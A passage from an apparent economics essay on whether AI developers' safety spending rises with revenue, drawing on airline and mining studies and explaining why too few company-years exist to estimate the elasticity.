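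Anthropic's operating loss shrank from about 181 per cent of revenue in the first half of 2025 to 4 per cent a year later, a change 23 times as large as the typical difference in Rose's airline data. Her estimate is no use for predicting the effect of a change this large, because no airline she studied went through anything similar. If applied anyway, it would predict 82 per cent fewer accidents. Profit margins also don't measure size, since an airline that doubles both its revenue and its costs keeps the same margin.

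The two effects should still apply to AI. The demand effect applies to a developer that is short of chips, because a chip used for an alignment experiment cannot serve a paying customer. Buying short-term compute at high prices, as Anthropic did in 2026, also makes every experiment more expensive. Money from outside the AI business is more like the cash that a gold mine receives from a silver mine. Google DeepMind, for example, can benefit from Alphabet's advertising income when demand for its own models is flat. If AI developers behave like the mines, their safety budgets should benefit more from such money than from a surge in customers.

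### What a test on AI developers would need

The same method would require figures for revenue and safety spending from several developers over several years, with one definition of safety throughout. A simple version would estimate:

ln(safety spending) = company constant + year constant + e × ln(revenue) + error

Here e is the revenue elasticity. The company constants account for lasting differences between developers, such as Anthropic's founding purpose. The year constants account for anything that affects every developer at once, such as a new law or the security incidents of 2026.

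Even with perfect cooperation from the companies, there would be very little data.

| Possible data | Observations | Unknowns to estimate | Observations to spare |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI, 2023–2026 | 20 | 9 | 11 |
| OpenAI and Anthropic only, 2023–2026 | 8 | 6 | 2 |
| Developers with consistent published safety spending | 0 | – | – |

The second row is more realistic than the first, because the other three developers do not have comparable revenue of their own. Its six unknowns are two company constants, three year constants (the fourth year is the baseline) and the elasticity.

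Even if OpenAI and Anthropic released their safety spending for all four years, two spare observations would be too few for a precise estimate. If each figure was typically off by 30 per cent and the estimated elasticity was 0.8, the 95 per cent confidence interval would run from about 0.04 to 1.56, given how the firms' revenue run rates grew. Safety spending could then have barely responded to revenue, or it could have grown much faster than revenue. Rose had 726 yearly observations of airlines, and she blamed small samples for earlier studies' failure to find much of a link between airlines' finances and their accidents.

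Quarterly figures would add less information than the same number of independent observations, because a company's budget usually changes little from one quarter to the next. Charles and colleagues faced a milder form of this problem. They had records from many mines but only 16 commodities, and all gold mines, for example, face the same price, so they checked their results with a method designed for small numbers of groups. Two AI companies would be far too few even for that method.

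Adding companies to the panel would help more than adding years. Another year of data from OpenAI and Anthropic would add two observations and one unknown to estimate, a net gain of one. A third developer with four years of figures would add four observations and one unknown, a net gain of three. MiniMax and Z.ai already publish accounts, so they could be included if they also reported safety spending.

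Even a large panel would need a source of revenue growth unrelated to safety, as world metal prices were for the mines. Otherwise, safety could affect revenue as well as the reverse, because a reputation for safety can attract customers and delaying a release for safety reasons can lose them. An unexpected change in Alphabet's advertising income might test the effect of cash on safety spending, but only if Google disclosed what DeepMind spends on safety.
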